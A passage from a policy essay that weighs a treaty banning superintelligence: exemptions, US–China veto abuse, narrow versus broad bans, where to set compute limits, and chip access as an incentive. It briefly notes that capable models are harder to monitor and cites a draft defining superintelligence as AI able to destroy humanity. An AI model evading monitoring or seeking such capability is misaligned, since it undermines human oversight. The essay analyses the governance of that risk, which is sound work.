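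As with methyl bromide, reviewers would depend on the applicant's own evidence, and they couldn't easily show that a smaller training run would have been enough. Testing during the run helps only if it reveals dangerous abilities in time. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

The United States and China could misuse their vetoes. Either could block the other's genuine experiments to hold back a rival. They could also trade approvals, each accepting a doubtful application from the other's laboratories. The default protects against deadlock but not against such a trade. Giving a veto to reviewers from countries without frontier laboratories would make the trade harder, though both governments would probably resist this.

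### A narrow ban or a broad one

Some campaigners would avoid most of these difficulties by banning only superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for an international ban on it, arguing that no technical solution in sight would keep people in control of it. US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent national ban and a new federal department to enforce it, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

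Nobody yet depends on superintelligence, so under a narrow ban hospitals, car makers and most software companies could continue as before and would have no reason to ask for exemptions. The Stockholm Convention's strict ban on methoxychlor met little resistance, probably for a similar reason. A rule without exceptions is also easier to explain, and officials cannot gradually loosen it by approving one reasonable request after another.

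Deciding where the ban begins is difficult. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't safely test for that ability. A narrow ban would also need a limit on compute or measured capability, set above today's best models so that companies could keep working. If the parties set the limit slightly too high, a legal training run could produce the prohibited system. Companies would also have a strong incentive to work right up to the limit.

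A broad ban with a low limit, like MIRI's, leaves more room for error. It also catches more harmless work, so it needs more exemptions, and each exemption gives somebody a stake in keeping it. The weakest part of the draft is its open-ended permission for other activities "deemed safe". The parties could remove much of the need for that permission by limiting the ban to general-purpose training. A self-driving system or a model trained only on X-rays would then fall outside the limit, subject to inspection of its training data. Only safety research would have a strong case for training a general model above the limit.

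How much added risk an exemption can justify depends on whether it changes a government's decision to join. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of somebody building the prohibited system within ten years is 30% if one of the two leading states stays out and 5% if both join. If that state would certainly join with the exemption and certainly stay out without it, the exemption could justify up to 25 percentage points of added risk. But if there is a 40% chance that the state would have joined anyway, the risk under a strict treaty is 20%, and the exemption can justify at most 15 points.

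For most countries other than the United States and China, access to chips may be a better reason to join than an exemption. Under the draft, members can buy AI chips and non-members normally can't, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members. The threat of losing access would do little to persuade the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and would become less persuasive to China as its own chip industry grows. Those two governments could demand exemptions that others could not, and they are also the best able to use an exemption to build the prohibited system.
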